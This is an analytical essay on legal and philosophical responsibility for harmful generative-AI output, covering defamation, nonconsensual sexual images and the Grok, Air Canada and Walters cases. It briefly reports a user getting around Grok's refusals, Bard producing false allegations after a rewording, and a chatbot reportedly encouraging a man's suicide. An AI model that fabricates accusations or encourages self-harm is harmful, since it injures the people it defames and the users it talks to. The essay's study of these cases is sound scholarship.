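# When a generative system counts as a tool and when it counts as an author of harmful content

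## Who takes part when a generative system produces harmful content

Generative AI systems, or generators, compose new text, images or sound on request. Some of their output would get a human writer or artist sued or prosecuted, such as a false report that a named person committed a crime, a sexual picture of someone who never posed for it, or instructions for hurting people. It is usually easy to say whose work such content is when a human produces it, but a generator's output involves several parties, each of whom did something necessary for it to exist. The user makes the request and receives the output. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, the statistical program at the system's core. The deployer offers that model to users as a product. In many disputes so far, one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

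Lawyers and philosophers disagree about which of these parties should answer for the content. Some of that disagreement turns on how generation works.

### How a request becomes an output

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, including the user's request and any part of the answer already written, to assign a probability $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ to each possible next token. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

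Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that after the words "She was accused of" a model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.3 and "theft" 0.2. It picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, so about three answers in ten will continue with "fraud" and two in ten with "theft". Each choice also affects what follows, because once "fraud" is in the text, a plausible continuation mentions a prosecutor and a sum of money. A long answer takes hundreds of such choices, so the same request can give quite different results. Always taking the most probable token would remove the variation, but *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) notes that models then tend to repeat the same text. Image generators vary for a similar reason, since most of them start from random noise, different each time, and remove it in steps guided by the request.

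Training of this kind rewards plausible text, whether or not it is true. A model with no further training rarely declines a question. If a user asks what a certain person was accused of, it will tend to produce an accusation, since that is what usually follows such a question. When Henderson and colleagues asked this about themselves, ChatGPT with the GPT-3.5 model produced the false claim that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and that association was probably enough to produce the claim. False reports of this sort often include invented quotations from real newspapers. The newer GPT-4 did not make the same claim about him, so the developer has at least some control over the error rate.

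### What each party decides

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe a supply chain of eight stages, from the books and pictures people make, through datasets, training and deployment, to the output and subsequent corrections. They wrote about copyright law, but their point that somebody makes choices with possible legal consequences at each stage also applies to harmful content. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so "the developer" may be more than one organisation.

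The developer chooses the training data. Nobody can read all of it, so developers rely on automatic filters to remove hateful material or dangerous knowledge, but the filters miss some of this material. Henderson and colleagues point to C4, a popular training dataset, which included text from a website that encouraged self-harm and gave detailed advice on it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of good answers, often written by paid contractors. This makes the model better at following requests, including harmful ones, so developers also train it to decline some of them.

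That training is imperfect. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to answer a plain question about what Henderson was accused of, but after a small change of wording it produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct. A developer afraid of libel could also overcorrect by tuning a model to write only flattering things about people, so that it omits real wrongdoing.

The deployer turns the model into a product that ordinary people can use. It writes the standing instructions, which the system places before every user's request to set its tone and limits. It decides whether the product accepts photographs, who may sign up, and what extra checks run on requests and outputs. It may also connect the model to a search engine, but the sources may still not fully support the answers. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Liu, Zhang and Liang in which the pages cited by AI search products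 fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. The deployer also decides what to promise. OpenAI's app store listing advertised "Instant answers", while the product itself carried a warning about inaccurate information.

Users choose the request and any material to upload. They can also run a request several times and keep the version they like, which gives them some control over the output even though they cannot choose each word. They then decide whether to share the result.

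### The main kinds of harm

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. "Publication" here means communicating the statement to anyone other than the person it is about. A false accusation that appears on one user's screen can therefore count as published if the user asked about somebody else. A user who forwards it publishes it again.

A sexual image of a real person made without their consent does harm even when everyone knows it is fake. This kind of content drew wide attention around the turn of 2026 because of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

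Dangerous instructions include both help for people who intend harm and bad advice to people who don't. OpenAI's testers found that an early version of GPT-4 readily answered requests for help with money laundering and making a dangerous chemical. US courts have not treated all human sources of harmful information alike. They refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for presenting a deadly species as edible, but the California Supreme Court held that employers could be liable for glowing references that helped a school administrator get a job where he sexually assaulted a student.

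When a chatbot encourages its user to self-harm, the user is the victim. In 2023 a Belgian widow said that a chatbot named Eliza had encouraged her husband to take his own life after six weeks of conversation about climate change. Anyone who argues that the user is always responsible for the output has to account for cases like this.

When a system copies existing work, the original writer or artist is also involved. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, more often when a passage occurs many times in the data. According to Lee and colleagues, whether the company shares liability for the copying can depend on what the user asked for.

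### Three cases

Three examples, chosen because the user's contribution differs so much between them, make the disagreements easier to see.

In the letter case, a user writes a letter accusing a neighbour of theft, knowing the accusation is false, and asks a generative system to correct the spelling and style. The system fixes the punctuation and smooths a few phrases, but every damaging claim was already in the user's draft. The user then sends the letter to the neighbour's employer.

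In the photograph case, a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a real person and asks in a few words for a sexualised version. The user supplies the face, the theme and the wish for such a picture, while the generator supplies the body, the pose, the lighting and nearly everything else. The user may not have the skill to make the picture by hand.

In the accusation case, a user asks an innocent question about a person, and the system describes a crime that never took place, with a court date and a quotation. The user did not supply or want the falsehood, and may well believe it.

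Small changes in a request can move it out of this last group. Henderson and colleagues compare four requests about a man they call Brian Lee. If a user asks a general question about him and the system answers that he committed a robbery he did not commit, the output is a false statement of fact. The same is probably true if the user asks what crimes he has committed. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the output is fiction, and a user who presents it as fact is the one who defames him. They find it harder to classify a request for facts supporting the claim that he committed a particular robbery, because the user might want a story or might believe the claim.

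### Cause, authorship, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and people who disagree about generated content are often answering different questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish between causing an event, having a duty that comes with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, draws similar distinctions: what made this happen, who is answerable, who is liable, and whose duty it was to act. For content, we can also ask who determined the words or the image, which is what authorship means here.

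Causation is the easiest condition to meet. Porter and colleagues adopt a test under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the photograph case, the user's request, the developer's training of the system and the deployer's decision to accept photographs of people all meet this test. An investigator can use the test to identify whom to look at, but it does not rank the causes and gives little help in deciding whom to blame.

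The author of a text is not always the person who caused it to exist or the person to blame for it. A politician who hires a speechwriter causes the speech to exist and answers for it, though someone else wrote it. "Author" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Porter and colleagues call a person the author of an event if it came about through that person's voluntary act. In that sense, a person can be the author of sending a letter that someone else wrote.

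On this account, a party is to blame only if it was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. AI systems are excluded because they cannot choose to act differently. The user in the accusation case helped to cause the output but had little reason to expect it. It is less clear whether the company is to blame, because nobody there foresaw that particular sentence, but the staff knew that the product would sometimes produce sentences like it.

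Observers tend to blame the nearest human. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. With a generator, the nearest human is the user. Several parties can also share the blame. According to *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), spreading responsibility over users, developers and institutions neither dilutes it nor makes the shares equal.

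Liability depends on legal rules, which need not follow blame. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. In US defamation law, a private person must show at least that the speaker should have known the statement was false, while a public figure must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Henderson and colleagues leave open whether a company must have had reason to expect a falsehood about Brian Lee in particular, or only about people in general.

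An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being to blame. *What's my role?* (2024) allows for this vicarious responsibility even without a causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. Conversely, Section 230, a 1996 US statute, may shield a blameworthy online service from a claim because it bars treating the service as the publisher or speaker of content provided by someone else.

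### Goffman's three roles

*Forms of Talk*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), makes a related distinction by splitting the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, but a conference interpreter may voice a translation of a speech that an aide wrote and a minister stands behind.

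A generator can separate the roles in the same way, though not equally in every case:

| Case | Animator | Author | Principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | The system displays the text; the user sends it | The user, apart from small changes of wording | The user |
| Photograph | The system displays the picture; the user may share it | The user for the subject and theme; the generator, if it can be an author, for most of what is visible | The user, if anyone |
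| Accusation | The system displays the text | The generator, if it can be an author | Nobody obvious |

In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) adapt the scheme to academic writing. They let several parties share a role and rename the author the "designer", so that a generator can do much of the wording without owning the ideas. The human remains the principal by deciding what to keep and stand behind. This works for a scholar who reads a draft before submitting it and for the letter case, but not for the accusation case, where the false statement has reached a reader before any human has approved it.

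They also argue that control over a text can make someone a principal. In 2025, the BBC followed legal advice and cut a remark from a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman before broadcasting it. In their view, this made the BBC a principal of the rest of the lecture. A deployer that filters outputs also has some control, although it sets rules in advance and does not read each answer.

Users seem unsure which role they hold. In *Når ChatGPT tager ordet*, Larsen (2024) interviewed three people who had each let ChatGPT write most of a draft email. At first they called ChatGPT a tool and the email their own work. When they imagined sending it, they said they had approved the content but the words were not really theirs. Three interviews cannot show how common this is, but the participants were drawing Goffman's distinction between principal and author without having heard of him.

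Goffman's author is "someone" who selects, and people disagree about whether drawing tokens from a probability distribution counts as selecting. Some consider the generator a tool and the user the author of whatever it produces. Others consider the output the company's own speech, because the company built, tuned and offers the system that composed it. Some hold that the system itself is the author, or that such content has no author. Others think that responsibility does not depend on authorship, and ask who had a duty to prevent the harm and the means to do so.

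## The view that the user is the author and the system is a tool

The simplest answer is that the company supplies a tool and users are responsible for what they ask it to produce, just as people are responsible for how they use other tools. A generator produces nothing until someone makes a request, and that person is often the only one who wanted that particular content to exist.

### The pen comparison

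The best-known slogan for this view comes from the Grok controversy. On 3 January 2026, amid complaints about sexualised pictures of real people on X, the social network that xAI owns, an account called DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen, which "doesn't decide what gets written", and put the responsibility on whoever is holding it. Musk replied that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (BestMediaInfo, *Grok users creating illegal content will face consequences, says Musk*, 2026).

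X's safety account repeated the warning and extended it to anyone "prompting" Grok for such content. It said X would remove the material, permanently suspend accounts and, where necessary, cooperate with the authorities. X also changed its terms of service, which from 15 January made users responsible for the AI-generated content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*.

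Musk argued in a post on 14 January that Grok generates images "only according to user requests", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*. He also wrote that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026) reports him saying that the company would fix the bug if someone manipulated Grok into doing something unexpected.

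A pen cannot refuse to write, and it has no bugs of this kind. Belanger (2026), in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, pointed out that Grok determines its own outputs. Even the post that compared Grok to a pen ended with the claim only that what you get "depends a lot" on what you put in, which leaves room for the system to contribute too.

Supporters of the view can still make their argument without comparing the system to a pen. They need to claim only that the system has no purposes of its own and that the user's purpose determines what matters about the output.

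An early version of the first claim dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything. *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul et al., 2024) describes a more recent argument by the philosopher Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which may be beautiful, valuable and unlike any earlier stone, but nobody calls the crust creative, because it has no beliefs or desires. If drawing tokens from a probability distribution is more like this geological process than like writing, the user is the only candidate for author.

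The second claim rests on users knowing things that companies don't, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed to a sexualised version, or whether an accusation will be used in a novel or sent to a neighbour's employer. A company held responsible for every harmful use would probably refuse many legitimate ones too.

xAI has made a version of this argument in court. Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI sued to stop it. The company said that it already prohibits such pictures without the subject's consent, and that the law would abridge the free-speech rights of Grok's users, according to MPR News (2026). That treats the pictures as the users' speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law in July and again in September, as the Minnesota Attorney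 General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). In between, a federal appeals court had put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The law has an exception for cases that require technical or artistic skill, so the legislature evidently did not think of a generator as just another drawing program.

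### Who makes the work

Copyright lawyers were arguing about who should own computer-generated works decades before ChatGPT. One argument for the user was that a developer creates only the potential for a work. Pamela Samuelson, an American law professor, argued along these lines in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986). The developer of an image generator, for example, makes millions of pictures possible without having any one of them in mind, and a user turns one of those possibilities into an actual picture. The developer has also already been rewarded by selling or licensing the program.

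If this argument is sound, it should apply to bad content as well as good. It would be odd if a developer had no claim to a poem that one user produced with the system, but counted as author of a libel that another user produced in the same way.

Applying the argument to harmful content raises two problems. First, it treats all the possible works alike, whereas training makes some outputs far more probable than others. A piano does not make one tune more likely than another, but the developer's work may make a model more likely to generate accusations of fraud. Second, the argument is about who deserves a property right, and many people are liable for harm caused by things in which they own no copyright. The user's claim to authorship is also weak, since the US Copyright Office does not consider prompts alone enough to make someone the author of an output.

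A second copyright argument concerns who makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), television companies sued Cablevision, a cable company, over a planned video recorder that kept customers' recordings on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. When a customer pressed "record", Cablevision's equipment recorded the program automatically. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy, because only the customer's conduct was volitional, meaning a choice to make that particular copy. The court distinguished asking an employee to copy something, where the employee also chooses to act, from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers.

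This volition rule supports the tool view better than the comparison with a pen does. The machine in the case was large and complicated, and the company kept it on its premises and ran it for profit, but the person who pressed the button, not the company, made the copy. A user who sends a request to a generator likewise gives a command to an automatic system, and no employee decides whether to carry it out.

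Cablevision's customers picked an existing programme and got a recording of it, whereas a generator's user gets a new picture or text, most of whose details the user did not pick. The court noted that Cablevision had less control over these recordings than over its video-on-demand service, where it chose the programmes on offer. It is hard to say which of the two services a generator resembles more, because nobody chose its output in advance. Lee and colleagues decline to say who should be liable for generated copies, and they warn courts against metaphors that make such questions look easier than they are.

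### Tools with lawful uses

Even if the user made the content, the company might be liable for helping. In copyright law this is contributory infringement, and the leading case on tools is *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony for selling the Betamax, a home video recorder, because buyers used it to copy films and programmes. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, but Sony won after one of them changed her mind.

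Borrowing a rule from patent law, the Court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a broadcast to watch later was such a use, partly because some copyright holders were happy with it. The children's television host Fred Rogers testified that he liked the idea of families recording his programme to watch together.

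In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court said that the Sony rule was about intent. A court may not infer that a company wants people to infringe merely because it sells a product that some of them misuse, but the company can be liable if other evidence shows that intent. Grokster and another company offered file-sharing software. They had sought out former users of Napster, a service known for pirated music, and had not tried to filter out infringing files. They also earned more from advertising as people used the software more. The Court said that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

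On 25 March 2026, *Cox v. Sony* considerably strengthened the rule. Sony and other record labels had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. In the two years at issue, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox, and seven of the nine justices held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement so that the service has no substantial lawful use.

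So the Sony rule now protects services as well as products. For over 50 years, appeals courts had also been willing to hold a company liable if it knew of a particular infringement and contributed significantly to it, and Ochoa thinks the decision seems to end that. He criticizes the change because Sony sold a machine and had nothing more to do with the buyer, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can cut off a user when it learns what that user is doing. The majority did not address this difference, which matters a good deal for generators because people use most of them as online services.

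AI companies soon invoked the decision. In June 2026 OpenAI relied on it against the New York Times, according to *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the image company Midjourney told a court in July that a group of film and television producers had no evidence that it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material.

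The defence has already failed once, at least at an early stage. Nvidia compared its general-purpose toolkit for building language models to Cox's internet service, but the toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a particular dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books. The court considered those scripts separately and let the claim proceed, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. A plaintiff in the photograph case could try the same approach by focusing on the photo-editing feature rather than the whole chatbot.

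I would guess that a court would find Cox of some help to the tool view outside copyright, since a concurring opinion cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) for the point that aiding and abetting a wrong generally requires an affirmative act meant to help. But Sony and Cox both concern only whether a company is liable for helping a user who committed the wrong. If the company itself made the picture or wrote the libel, neither case protects it. Defenders of the tool view must therefore first show that the user made the content, using the volition rule or something like it.

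### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI acted on Musk's warning and sued a user in federal court in Texas. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over the output of the company's own system. The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January post, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026).

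The defendant is a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts, deliberately got around Grok's safeguards, and turned ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexual images without the subjects' knowledge or consent. In the complaint, xAI stresses that Grok repeatedly refused his requests, which puts the blame on him for persisting.

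xAI claims that he broke his contract, because its terms prohibit this use. It asks the court to declare this, award unspecified damages and issue a permanent order against him. It also relies on a clause that requires users to cover the company's costs if someone else sues over their outputs. To show that it enforces its rules, xAI said that its 73,604 reports in 2026 to an American clearing house for child exploitation cases, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, had led to at least 244 arrests, and that it had suspended 52,222 accounts over the same period. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) gives the same figures.

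Critics noticed that a week earlier, lawyers in California had filed an expanded class action blaming xAI for images of this kind. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a single childhood photograph. According to the complaint, xAI's report to the clearing house contained only the original photograph, and the company did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images. If that is true, the number of reports is a poor measure of how useful they were.

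Mike Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), he objected that the complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the feature. Musk had used Grok to put himself in a bikini and had called the result "perfect". Praising a picture of himself is far from encouraging anyone to abuse a child. But under Grokster and Cox, whether a company can use its product's lawful uses as a defense depends on what it encourages, so a plaintiff would certainly bring up Musk's comment.

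xAI's suit and the suits against xAI are compatible. The man could have broken his contract and committed serious crimes while the company was also at fault for what it offered him. The clause about costs would have little to cover if nobody could successfully sue xAI. It can shift those costs to the user, if the user is able to pay, but the people in the pictures never agreed to xAI's terms and can still sue the company. A win for xAI would show that users must keep their promises to it, but not that they are the sole authors of what Grok produces.

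### The view applied to the three cases

The tool view gives the right answer in the letter case, since a better-punctuated libel is still the user's libel.

In the photograph case, this view is right to blame the user, who chose the victim and the kind of picture and could have left the photograph alone. X's comparison with uploading is less convincing. People who upload an illegal picture already have it, and the platform passes it on, whereas those who ask a generator for one may have only an ordinary photograph, and many would never obtain an illegal picture without the generator. It makes sense to punish both users equally, but the company's role in the two cases is quite different.

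The accusation case is the hardest for the view because the user did not want to accuse anybody. In an example from Gaut, which Ismayilzada and colleagues also describe, someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, and the spill makes a beautiful picture on a canvas. The person caused the picture but gets no credit for creating it. By the same standard, the user who asked the question should not get the blame for the libel.

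Defenders can reply that the tool was defective. When a ladder collapses, nobody calls the manufacturer the author of the fall, but the manufacturer may have to pay for it. This seems to me their best reply, and Musk's remark about fixing bugs fits it. But it makes the view much less attractive to companies, because they become responsible for false accusations as a matter of product safety. A user who repeats such an accusation as fact, after a warning that the system makes mistakes, may still deserve some blame.

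### Whether users choose words they cannot foresee

The main objection to the tool view is that it is hard to see how users can have written a sentence they did not choose and could not have predicted. Someone writing with a pen chooses every word, but someone using a generator sees the words only when they appear. This objection applies to more than innocent users.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for the results of what they knowingly start. Someone who sets fire to dry grass on a windy day is responsible for the houses that burn, even though they did not choose which ones. In her concurring opinion in Cox, Justice Sotomayor quoted a similar principle from American tort law, that a person can count as intending a consequence if they know it is certain, or substantially certain, to follow from what they do. The user in the photograph case could not predict the pose or the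 lighting, but knew that the result would be a sexual picture of that person.

I find this reply persuasive for images like that one, because the details hardly affect the wrong. Any sexualised version would have violated the person in the photograph. The details matter more in defamation, where the harm comes from a particular false claim. If a user asks for something damaging about a named colleague and the system invents an embezzlement, the user wanted a damaging statement and should answer for using it, although the system supplied the specific claim. If the user only asked where the colleague used to work, the reply doesn't apply, because the user didn't ask for anything damaging.

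The reply shows that the user is responsible but not that the user is the author, since the arsonist is to blame for the fire without having designed its path. The same reasoning also applies to others, such as a company that offers a generator to millions of people. The company knows that some of them will ask for harmful content and get it, so it too has knowingly started a process that leads to harmful content.

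Companies can reply that knowing some user will do wrong is different from knowing that a particular user is about to. Sotomayor accepted a version of that argument for Cox. She reasoned that even after several notices about one household, Cox would not know who in the house had shared the files, or whether a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password had. But Cox only carried files that other people had made, while xAI's computers receive the photograph and the request and make the picture themselves.

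## The view that the output is the company's own speech

If the company's computers compose the text, perhaps the company is the speaker. A chatbot's false accusation would then be like one printed in a newspaper. The company would be the publisher, with much the same responsibility for it as a newspaper has, and the user who asked the question would be a reader.

The difficulty with this view is that nobody at the company wrote, read or believed the output. Philosophers were working on this problem well before ChatGPT.

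### Speech by proxy

Philip Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, asked whether a computer program can be the source of a message, or only a channel for one in the way a telephone is. The programs he had in mind were modest by today's standards. One wrote a morning update for doctors on an infant in intensive care, and others gave driving directions. He used the term "speech actant" for any original source of a linguistic message, human or not, and set five conditions for being one:

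1. The content and force of the message are due to the entity, and depend on its own inferences and its own use of language.
2. The entity delivers the message actively, by uttering it.
3. It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance a good one in the context, such as relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to its other representations and behaviour, and to the truth.
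5. The message could in principle be insincere, meaning that it departs by design from the norms for assertions.

"Force" is a philosopher's term for what someone does with a sentence, such as asserting, asking or threatening.

The fifth condition looks like the hardest for a machine to meet. Bernard Williams, whose earlier account Nickel adapted, thought a mismatch between a simple machine's output and its internal state could only be a breakdown, not a lie. Nickel responds with the example of a car navigation system whose engineers take money from a coffee retailer to route drivers past its shops. The directions are wrong although nothing has broken, so the system is insincere in a derivative sense.

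The first condition can be met to different degrees. A thermometer fails it because its designer knows exactly what it will show at any temperature. Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which mention a roundabout at step 110, meet it to a much greater degree, because perhaps no human had ever thought of that list before the computer produced it.

Nickel excluded machine translators and summarisers because, although they do complicated things with language, they pass on an existing message without making observations of their own or drawing conclusions beyond the source text. That seems right for the letter case, where the system polishes an accusation the user had already written. But the summarisers of 2013 picked out whole sentences from a text and tidied them up, whereas a language model writes a new summary and can add a crime that the source never mentions. When it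 does, it is no longer passing on somebody else's message, even if the task is called "summarising".

Today's chatbots meet most of the conditions far better than the systems Nickel discussed. The fourth condition concerns how a system usually responds to evidence, so a chatbot can meet it and still make a false assertion, as in the accusation case, where the crime was invented. People believe the false assertion because the chatbot is usually accurate.

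Nickel proposed splitting the author's role in what he called proxy speech. The machine supplies the content, and the force comes from a person or company that law or convention makes answerable for it. He thought it absurd to hold computers themselves responsible for their output, because a machine cannot answer for a promise or vouch for its own reliability. For example, if Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour, she needs only enough competence to choose a brand and do the talking, and anyone who wants to know the reason for the purchase should ask Bart.

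A chatbot is sometimes the user's proxy, since the user gives the instructions, as Bart does. If a user has a system write a letter and then sends it, the system has written on the user's behalf. But a user who asks a question and reads the answer is the audience, and people don't make assertions to themselves by proxy. The remaining candidate for the speaker is whoever offers the system. The view is therefore much more plausible for answers to questions than for pictures or drafts that users order for their own purposes, and it is less useful in the photograph case.

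Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, adopted the idea of a proxy but objected that Nickel leaves it unclear whether his systems perform speech acts. A promise or an assertion cannot be made to some degree. Their own account starts from commitment. Someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania can be corrected if that is wrong, and blamed more seriously if it is a lie. The commitment can belong to someone other than the speaker. A spokesperson who announces that the city council approves money for a bus station is not approving it herself, and may have voted against it. On their account, a proxy can make assertions for its principal as long as it stays within what the principal is already committed to.

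Green and Michel imagine police robots that measure drivers' speeds, ask about the circumstances and choose between a warning and a small fine. Such a robot would warn drivers on behalf of the police department. Green and Michel claim only that these robots are possible, not that anyone had built one.

Libel is hard to attribute to the company because a proxy speaks for it only within a limited remit. Traffic law fixes what the police are committed to telling a speeding driver, but Google has no commitment about whether a given schoolteacher once committed fraud. An invented crime seems to fall outside anything the company authorised. Green and Michel offer sufficient but not necessary conditions, so their account doesn't rule out calling the libel the company's assertion, but it gives little support for doing so.

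### Air Canada and its chatbot

Nickel had foreseen a version of this. He imagined an airline whose ticket-selling program overlooks a recent price rise. The airline then says the agreements don't bind it because they never reflected its intentions.

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The policy was on another page of the site, which the chatbot's answer had linked to.

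The dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Christopher Rivers (2024) ruled mostly for the passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

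The answer contradicted the airline's policy, so the chatbot had gone beyond its remit, and the airline still had to pay. That makes the ruling more useful to this view than Green and Michel's account. But the ruling is limited because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care. Rivers found that duty in the relationship between a business and its customer. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so he did not make it liable for every error. An airline can easily check what its chatbot tells people about its own fares, but checking is much harder for a company whose chatbot answers questions about anyone, and the person it defames may never have been a customer.

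Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a generative system. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way.

### Whose knowledge counts

Defamation is a harder case for this view because liability depends partly on states of mind. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five elements under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, it reaches a third party, it refers to the plaintiff, the third party understands its defamatory character, and it causes injury. The plaintiff must also show fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", a misleading name for knowing or reckless falsehood.

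Because a company has no mind of its own, courts require a plaintiff who claims that it knew a statement was false to prove that the people in the company responsible for publishing the statement knew. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which concerned a paid advertisement containing errors. News stories in the newspaper's files contradicted the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show that the people responsible for publishing it knew it was false. By the same reasoning, the presence of the truth in a company's training data does not show that the company knew an output was false.

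A newspaper at least has an editor who can be questioned, but when a generative system produces a false account of a crime, the user may be the only person who sees it.

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that ordinary libel law could apply to AI companies. He told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that he began to wonder about the legal consequences in March 2023, after ChatGPT answered his queries with a false report that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The report included an invented quotation attributed to Reuters.

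His argument offers two ways to show fault. The first is notice. If someone tells the company that its system keeps producing a particular falsehood about them and the company does nothing, people there know about the falsehood, so the requirement of a human state of mind is no longer an obstacle. The second is negligent design. Private individuals can argue that the company failed to adopt a feasible safeguard, such as checking that a quotation exists before displaying it.

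Volokh does not think that warnings protect a company from liability. *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt on his blog, explains that a disclaimer cannot work as a contractual waiver because, even if users give up their own rights by accepting it, the person the output defames has not accepted it. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he wrote that the First Amendment should protect the output of AI programs as much as that of the *New York Times*, which people can still sue for libel.

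### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought an early case testing these ideas and lost. A journalist named Riehl, who sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link he provided. After more requests, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was invented, and he never published it.

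OpenAI initially blamed the user, arguing that Riehl had "misused the software tool intentionally", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules*. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, but it did so on three grounds of ordinary defamation law, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*.

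First, the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen the warnings, he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and the lawsuit was newer than ChatGPT's training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he also admitted he had not believed the output.

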